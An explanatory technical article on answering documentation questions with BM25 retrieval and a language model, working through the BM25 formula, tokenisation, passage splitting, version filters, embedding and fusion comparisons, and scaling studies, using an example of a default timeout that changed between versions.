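# Answering questions from documentation with BM25 retrieval and a large language model: when it helps and when it misleads

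## The pipeline and the three kinds of answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model. A program first searches a collection of text for material relevant to the question and adds it to the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from that text and from what it learned in training. Companies, software projects and research institutes use RAG to answer questions about their own documentation, such as product manuals, configuration guides and programming references. One of the oldest search methods still in wide use is BM25, a formula that ranks pieces of text by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight than common ones.

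Retrieved documentation can correct a model whose knowledge is out of date. It can also mislead the model if the search returns text that shares the question's words but concerns another product or release.

### From a page to an answer

Suppose a product's default timeout, the time it waits for a reply before giving up, changed between two releases. The default is 30 seconds on the version 2 page and 5,000 milliseconds (five seconds) on the version 3 page. A user asks, "What is the default timeout in version 3?"

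The product is invented, but changes like this are common. For example, version 3.0 of Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, raised one default timeout from 10 seconds to 45, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *What's New in Apache Kafka 3.0.0*.

Before anyone can ask a question, the system's builder splits the documentation into passages, the units that the search will return. Very small passages can separate a fact from its explanation, and very large ones bring in irrelevant text. *ESOFinder* (Sánchez-Sáez, Reinero and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the European Southern Observatory that answers astronomers' questions from more than 100 manuals and 3,500 web links. The program splits each document at its headings, then splits long sections again so that no passage runs much beyond 750 words, with a small overlap between neighbours. A team at IBM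 instead gives the model whole pages, which works for them because their writers keep each page short and self-contained (Packowski, Halilovic and colleagues, 2024, *Optimizing and Evaluating Enterprise Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*).

Splitting a page into passages can also remove context. If "version 2" appears only in the page's title, a passage reading "The default timeout is 30 seconds" no longer indicates which version it applies to. Sánchez-Sáez and colleagues address this kind of loss by having a language model write a short description of where each passage sits in its document, then attaching the description to the passage before indexing it.

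The next step is to build the inverted index that BM25 runs on. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) describes this index as a map from each word to the documents that contain it and the number of times it occurs in each. It resembles the index at the back of a book. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) point out in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* that the program never has to score a text that contains none of the question's words. This makes the search fast, but a search for "default timeout" will miss a passage that reads "the client gives up after five seconds".

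When the question arrives, the program scores the matching passages and sorts them. Both timeout passages contain "default" and "timeout", so little separates them except the "3", and only if the number survived the cutting. The program keeps the top k passages, where k is the retrieval depth. The observatory's assistant passes at most eight to the model. With k set to 2, the prompt for the timeout question could look like this:

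```
Answer the question using only the passages below.
If they do not contain the answer, reply that you cannot answer.

Passage A (Configuration guide, version 2):
The default timeout is 30 seconds.

Passage B (Configuration guide, version 3):
The default timeout is 5,000 milliseconds.

Question: What is the default timeout in version 3?
```

The model now generates its answer, which is easy with this prompt. It would be much harder if the labels were missing, or if k were 1 and the version 2 passage ranked first. Some systems add a check before this step. The observatory's assistant requires a passage to reach a minimum score. If none does after two more searches with a reworded question, the program sends the user a standard fallback reply without asking the model for an answer.

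### Origins

BM25 comes from a research group at City University in London that built a search system named Okapi. The group entered Okapi in TREC, a series of conferences at which teams ran their search engines on the same collections and queries. For the third conference, in November 1994, Robertson, Walker and colleagues (1994) merged two of their earlier formulas, BM11 and BM15, which treated document length differently. ("BM" stands for "best match".) In *Okapi at TREC-3*, they wrote that the new function seemed able to give slightly better results but required guessing one more parameter. They also tested scoring passages, which were runs of consecutive paragraphs. This gave only a small improvement over scoring whole documents, though the gain grew when the program also added related words to the query.

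The formula rests on older theory, which Robertson and Zaragoza trace to work from the 1970s and 1980s. A search engine cannot determine for certain which documents a user wants, so the best it can do is rank them by estimated probability of relevance, where "relevant" means roughly that the user would like to be pointed to the document. The derivation of the formula preserves this ranking but drops quantities needed to calculate an actual probability. A BM25 score is therefore not the probability that a passage is relevant, let alone that it answers the question. If someone forgot to index the version 3 page, for example, the version 2 page may rank first in its place.

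The name "retrieval-augmented generation" dates from 2020, when Lewis, Perez and colleagues published *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a language model to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, and trained the model and part of the search component together. They used embedding retrieval, which compares numerical representations of meaning instead of matching words, and included BM25 only as a comparison. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, replacing their trained retriever with BM25 lowered the share of exactly matching answers from 44.0% to 31.8%. BM25 did slightly better on a test that involved checking claims against Wikipedia, and the researchers suggest this may be because those claims are full of names.

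Most builders today train nothing and put the retrieved text in front of an existing model's input, a design that Ram, Levine and colleagues studied in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023). This works even when the builder can reach the model only through a company's paid interface. With BM25 as the retriever, models predicted the next words of a text about as well as models two to three times their size did without retrieval, and BM25 beat three ready-made embedding retrievers at this task. Ram and colleagues also tested question answering, where retrieval raised one model's score (LLaMA-13B) on Natural Questions from 12.0% to 31.0%, but they used an embedding retriever for that experiment. The paper is therefore good evidence for putting text in the prompt, but it does not show how well BM25 finds text that answers questions.

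### Three answers and three outcomes

An evaluator can learn what retrieval contributes by comparing three kinds of answer. The model gives a closed-book answer with no retrieved text, and it gives another answer with BM25 passages in the prompt. An expert-edited answer is a model's draft that someone who knows the subject has corrected.

Support work often produces expert-edited answers. At the observatory's helpdesk, the assistant drafts a reply to each request, and the astronomer handling the request may use the draft in the response. Packowski and colleagues keep a related set of model-generated answers that were later evaluated as useful, and reuse them when the same question returns. Before reusing an answer, their program checks that the pages behind it have not been updated. Even if an expert was right to approve "30 seconds" when version 2 was current, the saved answer would mislead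 a version 3 user.

Any of the three answers can end in one of three outcomes:

| Reply to "What is the default timeout in version 3?" | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| "5,000 milliseconds", or "5 seconds" | Correct |
| "The default timeout in version 3 is 30 seconds." | Confident error |
| "The passages cover only version 2, so I cannot answer for version 3." | Abstention |

A confident error is a wrong answer given with no warning that it might be wrong. Accuracy alone does not distinguish confident errors from abstentions. Two systems that each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly have the same accuracy, even if one abstains on the remaining 20 and the other invents answers. When the first system abstains, its users can check the manual, but users of the second may configure a server with the wrong value.

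The second pattern is common. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system for documentation with many versions and also ran it without its record of changes between versions. Without that record, about 88% of the system's failures on questions about such changes were confident errors. In one case, the model gave the version as 3.7 when the right answer was 3.13.

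Faithfulness is how well the retrieved text supports an answer's claims, while correctness is whether the answer agrees with the facts, regardless of the retrieved text. If the only passage in the prompt reads "The default timeout is 30 seconds", without naming a version, the answer "30 seconds" is faithful to the passage but wrong about version 3.

Lewis and colleagues tested how much a system's answers depend on its index by changing the index and keeping the model the same. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built one index from each date's Wikipedia, and asked who held each office. With the index from the matching year, the system named the right person 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the 2018 index it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 index only 4% of the 2018 leaders. In the mismatched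 cases, the model was presumably reporting what the other year's pages contained. This behavior is useful when the index is current, but it leads to confident errors when the index is out of date.

Conversely, on Natural Questions the same system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held useful clues, but part of this success must have come from the model's training. An answer can also be both wrong and unsupported by the retrieved text, even when the prompt includes a good passage. Packowski and colleagues asked their system for the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, which is 280 parts per million, and it replied 180. The article it drew on contained both numbers, but 180 was the level during the ice ages. A small edit to the article's wording fixed the answer.

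### Why documentation is a special case

Much research on RAG uses Wikipedia and general-knowledge questions. Technical documentation differs from these in ways that affect both the model and the search.

The facts in documentation change after a model's training ends, and it is hard to tell which changes the model has seen. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models show more than one partial cutoff date, possibly because training happens in stages. Even a model that has seen a change may give the older fact. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), ten models specified versions of software libraries that were older than the models' own cutoffs by a median of 9 to 31 months. This is probably because older releases have had more time to accumulate mentions in the training text. For the same reason, a model could have read the version 3 page and still answer "30 seconds".

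*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem across 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Even strong models of spring 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. Stating the required version in the prompt did not improve accuracy, but adding a description of the function, with its name removed, raised it by 10 to 20 points. These were coding tasks, and the main runs did not use extended reasoning. Repeating the test with reasoning on three models raised the scores but did not close the gap. The result suggests that adding "in version 3" to a question does little to improve a closed-book answer. It also favours searching before every answer over letting the model decide when to search, because a model that lacks information about a change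 gives no sign that a search is needed, as Cipollone and colleagues note.

Retrieval also has trouble with near-identical pages, which are common because documentation often keeps one page per release, with only a line or two changed. In an example from Stuhlmann and colleagues, one component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, gained a "bias" setting in version 2.1. When asked for the setting's default value in version 2.0, which doesn't have it, a standard system ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, below all the later pages that describe the setting. Over 869 questions on versioned software documentation, standard RAG answered between 34% and 58% correctly, depending on the model that wrote the answers. Those systems used embedding retrieval, so the figures do not carry over directly to BM25. BM25 does treat a version number as a word to match, but it also gives near-identical pages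 near-identical scores.

BM25 suits documentation because documentation is full of exact names for settings, functions, commands and error codes. Sánchez-Sáez and colleagues keep a BM25 index beside their embedding index because instrument names and acronyms can be hard to tell apart by meaning. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) makes the same point about questions asked inside companies, where the questions' precise wording favours exact matching and misleading documents tend to be similar in meaning but factually wrong. Running both kinds of search and merging the results is now standard practice, according to *Hierarchical BM25* (2026). Exact matching helps most when the name is rare. Kafka's "session.timeout.ms" rarely appears outside passages about that setting, whereas the "3" in "version 3" also appears in numbered steps, dates and port numbers throughout a manual.

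## How BM25 scores a passage

BM25 ranks passages by adding up a number for each of the question's words that a passage contains. A word adds more when few other passages contain it, when the passage repeats it, and when the passage is short. The calculation uses only counts, so it is easy to do by hand. For the timeout question, BM25 can rank the page for the wrong version first.

### The formula

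The program scores each word of the question as follows, then adds the results together:

```
word score = IDF × f(k1 + 1) / (f + k1(1 − b + b × length / average length))

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))
```

N is the number of passages in the index, n is the number of passages that contain the word, and f is the number of times the word occurs in this passage. Length is the passage's length in words. The builder of the system chooses the constants k1 and b.

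Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is. In an index of 1,000 passages, a word that occurs in 20 of them has an IDF of 3.89, and a word that occurs in all of them has an IDF of 0.0005. Because IDF is a logarithm, extremely rare words get only a little more weight than fairly rare ones. Radha and Goktas (2026) argue in *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization* that this is a weakness in code search, where a name found in a single file is often exactly what the user wants. In their collection of 182,440 pieces of Go code, a name that occurs in one piece has only about 1.4 times the weight of a name that occurs in 50.

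Replacing the logarithm with a steeper function raised ranking quality on the Go collection from 0.26 to 0.49. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant results near the top of the first ten. The 0.49 came from a setting chosen using the test questions themselves, but a setting estimated from the collection alone still reached 0.45. On three collections of ordinary text, the change made no clear difference. Documentation mixes prose with identifiers, so its gain is hard to predict from these results.

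The rest of the formula turns the count f into a multiplier for the IDF. In a passage of average length with k1 at 1.2, one occurrence gives a multiplier of 1, two give 1.375 and four give 1.69. The multiplier always stays below k1 + 1, which is 2.2 here. It levels off because repetition suggests that a passage is about the word, but a tenth mention adds little evidence to the first nine. A higher k1 lets repetition count for more. At k1 = 0, the multiplier is 1 for any word that occurs, regardless of how often.

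The constant b controls how much BM25 corrects a word's count for the length of the passage, from not at all (b = 0) to fully (b = 1). A long passage may repeat a word because its writer is wordy, in which case the count should shrink in proportion to the length. It may also be long because it covers more material, in which case it should not be penalised. BM25 does not distinguish between these cases, so a value of b between 0 and 1 serves as a compromise.

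### The timeout question, worked through

Suppose the index holds 1,000 passages, and each of the two configuration pages is a single passage of average length. Every passage begins with its page's title, which includes the word "version". The version 2 page discusses timeouts at some length, while the version 3 page only states the new value. The builder has set k1 to 1.2 and b to 0.75. The program ignores the stop words "what", "is", "the" and "in", which are too common to help a search.

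| Word | Passages with the word | IDF | Version 2 page | Version 3 page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| timeout | 20 | 3.89 | 4 times: 6.58 | once: 3.89 |
| default | 200 | 1.61 | twice: 2.21 | once: 1.61 |
| 3 | 150 | 1.89 | never: 0 | once: 1.89 |
| version | 1,000 | 0.0005 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Total | | | 8.79 | 7.39 |

The version 2 page ranks first for a question about version 3. Only the "3" in the question distinguishes the two versions, and matching it adds 1.89 points. The version 2 page gains 2.69 points from its three extra mentions of "timeout" and another 0.60 from its second "default". The word "version" has almost no effect because every passage contains it.

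### Variants and defaults

Search programs implement BM25 in slightly different ways. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, compared eight variants on three collections of news articles and found no significant differences in ranking quality. On one collection, average precision ranged only from 0.2516 to 0.2571. They add that other choices, such as which stop words to remove, often make a larger difference.

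The original BM25 formula had no "1 +" inside the logarithm, so the IDF was negative for any word found in more than half the passages. In the timeout example, "version" would have an IDF of −7.60, and a passage's score would drop for containing the word. Lucene, the open-source search library used in Elasticsearch and many other products, adds the 1 to prevent this.

Lucene also used to multiply each score by (k1 + 1) and no longer does. The factor remains in Apache Lucene's *Class LegacyBM25Similarity*, which the project has marked as outdated. Dropping the factor divides every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, but the two timeout pages would score 4.00 and 3.36 instead of 8.79 and 7.39. A builder who rejects passages below a minimum score would have to reset that minimum after switching between versions of the formula.

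The default values of k1 and b also vary. Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity* gives k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, while Anserini, a research toolkit built on Lucene, uses 0.9 and 0.4. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) describes 1.5 and 0.75 as the standard defaults. Radha and Goktas attribute that same pair to Lucene, although Lucene's documentation gives k1 as 1.2. Anyone who reports a BM25 result should therefore state the variant and both constants.

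Programs also differ in how they treat a word that the question repeats. Hwang and colleagues count it once. Sharifymoghaddam, Vasudeva and Lin (2026) tried to reproduce the published BM25 results for BRIGHT, a set of long questions that require reasoning. They found that those results relied on a poorly documented variant that also applies BM25's weighting to the words of the question. The difference hardly matters for a one-line question but could matter when a user pastes in a whole error log.

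### No setting suits every collection

Changing k1 is enough to reverse the order of the timeout pages:

| k1 and b | Version 2 page | Version 3 page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, any b | 5.50 | 7.39 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 8.14 | 7.39 |
| 1.2 and 0.75 | 8.79 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 and 0.75 | 9.37 | 7.39 |
| 25 and 1 | 17.04 | 7.39 |

The version 3 page has the same score throughout because a single occurrence in a passage of average length always has a multiplier of 1. With k1 at 0, the version 2 page gets no credit for repetition and drops to second place. The order changes at a k1 of about 0.6, below all of the defaults above. With the values that *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) uses for searching long documents, the wrong page scores more than twice as much as the right one.

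Repetition is useful evidence of a passage's topic, though not of the version it covers, so setting k1 to 0 would be a mistake. Suppose a version 2 user asks only for "the default timeout", and the index holds both a page about timeouts and a release note that mentions each word once in passing. With k1 at 0, the two tie at 5.50. With k1 at 1.2, the page scores 8.79 and the release note still scores 5.50, so the more relevant passage ranks first.

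The length correction can also help or hurt. With the same word counts and the usual settings of 1.2 and 0.75, the version 2 page would score about 7.3 if it were twice the average length, and the version 3 page would narrowly rank first. If the version 3 page were the long one instead, its score would fall to 5.25.

Tests on real collections show the same dependence. *BM25S* (Lù, 2024) compares settings on 15 public search tests, using nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. Lucene's implementation averaged 39.9 with k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, and 41.1 with k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4. The gap was wider on some individual tests. On ArguAna, which tests finding counterarguments, the first setting scored 48.7 and the second 40.8. On FEVER, which tests finding evidence about factual claims, the first scored 50.3 and the second 63.8.

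None of those collections is product documentation, and the theory behind BM25 does not supply values for k1 and b, so the only reliable way to choose them is to collect real questions about the documentation, mark the passages that answer them, and compare settings on that set. The set needs to include questions whose answers depend on the version, because a setting can do well on average and still fail on those.

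### What the score leaves out

BM25 works only from counts, so two passages of the same length that contain the same words equally often get the same score, even if they mean different things.

BM25 also gives no credit for synonyms, so a search for "default timeout" misses a passage about a client that "gives up after five seconds". Search researchers call this vocabulary mismatch. In technical work, the problem can go beyond synonyms. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) studies requests for power-grid simulations. An engineer might ask for an "N-1 contingency screen", which checks whether the grid can survive the loss of any one component. The useful documentation describes the functions needed for that job and may not contain the engineer's phrase. Wu and colleagues note that existing retrieval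 methods match the surface text of a request and do not estimate which functions it needs.

A common remedy is to add related words to the query. The program can do this automatically by assuming that the top few passages are relevant and taking words from them. This tends to help on average, but it can make the ranking worse when the first results are poor. In the timeout example, the top passage is the version 2 page, so the program might add "30" and "seconds" to the query, which would increase that page's lead.

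BM25 also does not account for negation. It gives "The default timeout is no longer 30 seconds" the same points for "default" and "timeout" as "The default timeout is 30 seconds". Common English stop-word lists include "no" and "not", so the program may remove these words before scoring.

Word order doesn't affect the score either. Instructions for moving from version 2 to version 3 contain the same words as instructions for moving from version 3 to version 2. A builder can recover some of the order by indexing phrases as if they were single words. Suppose the exact phrase "version 3" occurs in 100 of the 150 passages that contain a "3". Its IDF would be 2.30, and adding it would raise the version 3 page's score from 7.39 to 9.69, above the version 2 page's 8.79. But the phrase would not match "v3" or "release 3", and someone has to decide which phrases to index. In experiments on general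 search, using word positions has improved results only slightly on average.

Most importantly for documentation, the score does not reflect which product or version a sentence is about. Any "3" counts as a match, so a single instruction numbered 3 on the version 2 page would raise that page's score from 8.79 to 10.69. Even with k1 set to 0, that page would tie with the right one. An upgrade guide might include the sentence "Before version 3, the default timeout was 30 seconds." It contains all the important words of the question, including the exact phrase "version 3", but gives the old value.

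### Cutting text into words

Before the program can count words, it has to split the text into pieces called tokens, which are roughly words. This step is called tokenisation. The program needs to tokenise questions and passages in the same way, or identical words may fail to match.

Ready-made tools split text in very different ways. The BM25 component in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, splits only at white space by default. Lù's program keeps runs of two or more letters, digits or underscores and discards everything else. Elastic's *Word delimiter graph token filter* describes an option in Elasticsearch that splits at punctuation, at changes between lower and upper case, and between letters and digits.

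| Text | White space only | Runs of two or more characters | Punctuation, case and digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| version 3? | version / 3? | version | version / 3 |
| max_retries | max_retries | max_retries | max / retries |
| v3.1 | v3.1 | v3 | v / 3 / 1 |

Splitting only at white space leaves the question mark attached, so the "3?" in the timeout question does not match the "3" in the page title. LangChain's default also keeps capitals, so "Timeout" at the start of a sentence does not match "timeout". LangChain's guide suggests supplying a function that splits text into words properly, but users can easily forget this simple step.

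Lù's rule removes single characters, including the lone "3". The version 3 page then scores 5.50 against the other page's 8.79, and setting k1 to 0 no longer corrects the ranking because both pages score 5.50. The same rule deletes "2.0" and "2.1" and turns "3.13" into "13". *Practical Code RAG at Scale* (2025), a study of retrieval for code completion, used a word splitter that removes all numerals. With BM25, it gave about the same accuracy as splitting text into smaller word fragments and took a ninth of the time to build the index. On versioned documentation, that splitter would delete the only token that distinguishes the two timeout pages.

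Splitting at every boundary lets a user who types "max retries" find "max_retries", but it also makes "v3.1" and "v1.3" identical to BM25, because both become "v", "3" and "1" and BM25 ignores order. Elasticsearch can keep the original token alongside its parts, which restores the difference. Elastic warns that the index does not support the resulting overlapping tokens directly, so the builder has to add another filter to flatten them. Lower-casing should come after splitting, since the splitting filter uses capitals to find the boundary in a name like "maxRetries".

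The evidence on splitting identifiers comes mostly from code search. Radha and Goktas found that indexing whole identifiers together with their parts removed most of the benefit of their modified formula, so they recommend changing the tokenisation first where the builder controls it. In Python, however, where names tend to be ordinary words joined by underscores, splitting them made search worse. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) reports that splitting identifiers helped BM25 in one configuration, but that indexing whole files helped more in Python. For documentation, indexing both whole identifiers and their parts is probably safer, because some users will paste the exact name of a setting and others will describe it in plain words.

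Stemming cuts words back to a common root so that "timeouts" matches "timeout". In Lù's comparison, it raised the average score from 38.4 to 39.7. The score on a test of finding duplicate questions rose from 74.8 to 80.4, but the score on one test on arguments fell from 35.8 to 33.1. Removing stop words changed the average by only 0.1, probably because IDF already gives common words little weight. There is a reason to keep stop words in programming documentation, since "if", "for" and "not" can be the keywords a user is asking about.

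### Splitting and labelling passages

How a builder divides pages into passages affects every count in the formula. Suppose the builder cuts every page in half, which also halves the average length, and the version 2 page's mentions of "timeout" and "default" divide evenly between its halves. If the IDF values stay the same, each half scores 6.95. If all the version 3 page's matching words land in one half, that half still scores 7.39 and now ranks first. But if the cut separates the page's title from the sentence that gives the value, the passage with the answer loses the "3" and its score drops to 5.50.

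Hwang and colleagues compared two ways of splitting US Department of Energy handbooks into passages, which a model used to answer exam questions for nuclear reactor operators. One method cut the text into pieces of 1,000 characters, each sharing 200 characters with the next. The other followed the handbooks' section headings and produced passages averaging about 1,435 characters. With the original model, the section-based passages led to more correct answers, 64.6% against 62.3%. After the researchers trained the model further on similar exam questions, the fixed-length pieces did better, at 79.8% against 77.6%.

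The researchers suggest that the overlap suited the trained model because it repeats statements across passages. The gaps are only about two points on 697 questions, and the researchers did not test them for significance, so the result is weak evidence for either method. It is still a good reason to retest the splitting after changing the model.

Overlap is a disadvantage when the retrieval depth k is small, because two passages containing the same sentence can take up two of the k places. The splitting method also affects how much b matters. Section-based passages vary in length, so b can change their ranking. When all passages have nearly the same length, the length ratio is always close to 1 and b has almost no effect.

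Adding the page title to each passage helps keep a fact together with its version. In the timeout example, the title supplies the "3" that raises the version 3 page from 5.50 to 7.39, still below the top score of 8.79. Repeating the title five times in every passage would raise that page to 8.86, ignoring the small change in length, and rank it first. The version 2 page would gain almost nothing, because the "2" in its title is not in the question. Some search engines can achieve the same effect by giving title words more weight. But as with k1, a title weight that fixes this question may harm others, for example by favouring pages whose titles match the question but whose text does not.

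A more dependable method is to store the version as a separate label on each passage and exclude other versions before ranking. For the timeout question, this excludes the version 2 page, however often it mentions timeouts. Stuhlmann and colleagues found that organising the index by version and filtering on it raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points over ordinary retrieval. In one comparison, a simple filter on stored labels reached 85.5% and a more elaborate graph of documents and versions reached 86.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers ranked passages with embeddings, but the filter is applied before ranking, so it should help BM25 as well.

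The version labels can take little effort to produce. When Stuhlmann and colleagues tested software documentation, accuracy differed by no more than three points between reading the versions from file names and headers and having a language model extract them. Release dates are a poor substitute because projects often maintain several versions at once. For example, Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day.

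A filter depends on knowing which version the user means. Stuhlmann and colleagues have a language model read the version from the question, but many users never mention one. Filtering also fails on questions such as "When did the default timeout change?" if each version's page gives only that version's value and no release note mentions the change. The system then has to compare the two pages, but a filter that keeps only version 3 removes one of them.

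## Choosing the search method, the number of passages and the prompt

Even with a version filter, the builder still has to decide how to rank the remaining passages, how many to give the model, and how to lay them out in the prompt. The program can rank passages with BM25, with embedding retrieval, or by merging the two rankings. The builder can also leave the searching to an agent, a language model that runs a search, reads the results and decides whether to search again.

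### BM25 or embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts every passage in advance, then converts each question and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. It can therefore find the "gives up after five seconds" passage that BM25 misses. But embeddings can miss rare words and identifiers, and the two timeout pages would probably get very similar numbers.

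In 2021, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues released BEIR, a set of public search tests on varied subjects. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) reports that BM25 often beat the early embedding models on subjects they had not been specially trained on. For years, builders cited this result as a reason to keep BM25.

Embedding models have since improved relative to BM25. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) compared BM25 with five embedding models on seven of the BEIR collections, using nDCG@10 to measure ranking quality. BM25 beat a small model from 2021 on three collections, but lost on all seven to BGE-small (2023) and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (2025). On financial questions, BM25 scored 0.24 and the Qwen3 model scored 0.47. The gap was much smaller on scientific claims, where BM25 scored 0.66 and the Qwen3 model scored 0.70.

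Some published leads for embeddings over BM25 are larger than they should be, because researchers often run BM25 with settings that suit embeddings. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, the task was to find the code files that a described change would affect. When both methods searched 1,000-character pieces, embeddings led by 0.121 on carefully written descriptions. When BM25 searched whole files, the lead fell to 0.034. On developers' own unedited descriptions, embeddings kept a lead of 0.059 to 0.125.

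### Merging two rankings

A builder who wants both exact matching and matching by meaning can run both searches and merge the results. The scores themselves are hard to combine, since a BM25 score might be 8.79 and an embedding similarity 0.71. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

```
RRF score = 1 / (60 + BM25 rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)
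```

The constant 60 is the usual choice. A passage missing from one list gets nothing for that list. For the timeout question, the two searches might rank four passages like this:

| Passage | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | RRF score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 3 page | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |
| Version 2 page | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 |
| Upgrade guide | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
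| Troubleshooting page ("gives up after five seconds") | not found | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

The right page narrowly comes first. If the embedding search had placed the version 2 page third and the upgrade guide fourth, the version 2 page would have come first by less than 0.00001. RRF favours pages that both searches rank highly, and these can include pages for the wrong version.

The troubleshooting page comes last even though the embedding search ranked it first. With a constant of 60, a passage ranked 61st on both lists scores higher than one ranked first on one list and missing from the other. Each search should therefore return many more passages than the model will receive, so that a good passage doesn't lose half its score by falling just outside a short list. Chauhan and Agarwal merge the top 100 from each search.

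They also found that the documentation for Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain either recommends RRF or describes no other way to merge rankings. But in their tests, RRF beat embeddings alone on only two of the seven collections, and on both of those BM25 and embeddings were about equally good. Where embeddings were clearly better, giving BM25 equal weight usually made the ranking worse.

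A weighted mix did better. It rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and then averages them, here with 70% of the weight on embeddings. The mix beat embeddings alone on all seven collections, by 0.008 to 0.051, although it lowered the score on 8% to 21% of individual questions. It did worst on the few questions where only BM25 had put a relevant document in its top ten, scoring lower than BM25 alone at least 87% of the time. A search for an exact error code could easily be such a question, so those searches are worth testing separately.

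Other studies suggest that the benefit of merging depends on how strong each search method is. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, BM25 scored 0.432, embeddings 0.533 and merging with RRF 0.551 on 539 code-search questions held out for the final test. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026), merging with BM25 reliably helped middling embedding models on BRIGHT, the set of long reasoning questions, but sometimes harmed the strongest models.

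Picking the right method for each question would be better still, but nobody seems to know how. *Embeddings vs. Grep* describes about 30 programs built to make that choice. The best gained 0.005 over always merging, which could have been chance.

### What happens as the collection grows

Most comparisons use a collection of fixed size. *BM25 Wins at Scale*, published in July 2026, tested the same 500 questions as the collection grew from 1,144 documents to 511,959. The documents belong to an invented company and include wiki pages, chats, support tickets and e-mails.

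The smallest collection held every document needed to answer the questions, plus 326 misleading documents. A language model had selected these because they covered the same subject as a right document but gave the wrong version, date or decision. The researchers then added the company's other documents in 27 steps, each enlarging the collection by about 25%. The model Qwen3.6-27B wrote all the answers. BM25 and embedding retrieval each gave it five passages of up to 1,200 tokens.

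A judge model, which is a language model that grades answers, compared each reply with a reference answer. A wrong reply scored zero, and any other reply scored the percentage of the reference facts it contained.

| Documents | BM25 | File-searching agent | Embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
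| 511,959 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

The file-searching agent had no index. It could list folders, open files and search for exact text with grep, a standard command that finds matches without ranking them. It scored slightly higher than BM25 on the smallest collection but 20 points lower on the largest, where it ran out its limit of 80 model calls on 31% of questions.

The likely cause is that the file-searching agent had trouble finding the right documents, though it read them well when it found them. In a second test, on 150 of the questions, the agent found at least one right document for 39% of the questions at full size, compared with 72% for BM25. The agent averaged 85.9 on the questions where it found one, and BM25 averaged 73.8 on the questions where BM25 found one.

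The researchers then gave the same agent a BM25 search tool in place of the file commands:

| Method, at full size | Score on 150 questions | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25, one search | 54.8 | 5,800 |
| File-searching agent | 36.9 | 895,000 |
| Agent using BM25 | 69.4 | 101,000 |

The agent using BM25 scored almost 15 points higher than a single BM25 search but used about 17 times as many tokens. The extra tokens are most justified for questions that need several documents. With 42,587 documents, even the file-searching agent scored only 56 on questions that required a complete list, and BM25 scored 27.

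The study's results are hard to generalize because its company is synthetic and its questions contain precise terms that suit exact matching. When the researchers reworded about 150 questions, BM25 scored 63.9 on the smallest collection, still ahead of embeddings at 51.8 but now behind the file-searching agent at 73.3. They ran this check only on collections of 1,144 and 2,254 documents, so it is unclear whether BM25 would still lead on reworded questions at full size.

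The embedding model was also small, with 0.6 billion parameters. Other 2026 studies use a model from the same family that is 13 times larger, and that model might have narrowed the 20-point gap. The researchers did not test a merged BM25 and embedding ranking, so the study does not show whether BM25 alone is better than a combination.

How the traps were found is a smaller concern. For each question, ten candidates came from BM25 and ten more from the embedding search, which for most questions covered only BM25's top 200. This selection cannot explain the gap at full size, because the traps were the company's own documents, all of which are in the full collection. It does affect the smaller collections, which lack the misleading documents that only an unrestricted embedding search would return. Part of the decline in the embedding scores may come from those documents being added as the collection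 grows.

The study is good evidence for starting with BM25 when the collection is large and the questions are precisely worded. It provides much less evidence about searches where users describe a problem in their own words.

### Agents that search repeatedly

Hsu and colleagues tested a BM25 agent called Pi-Serini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. The agent can search, page through the ranked results and open documents. With GPT-5.5 as its model, it answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, at about 35 cents each.

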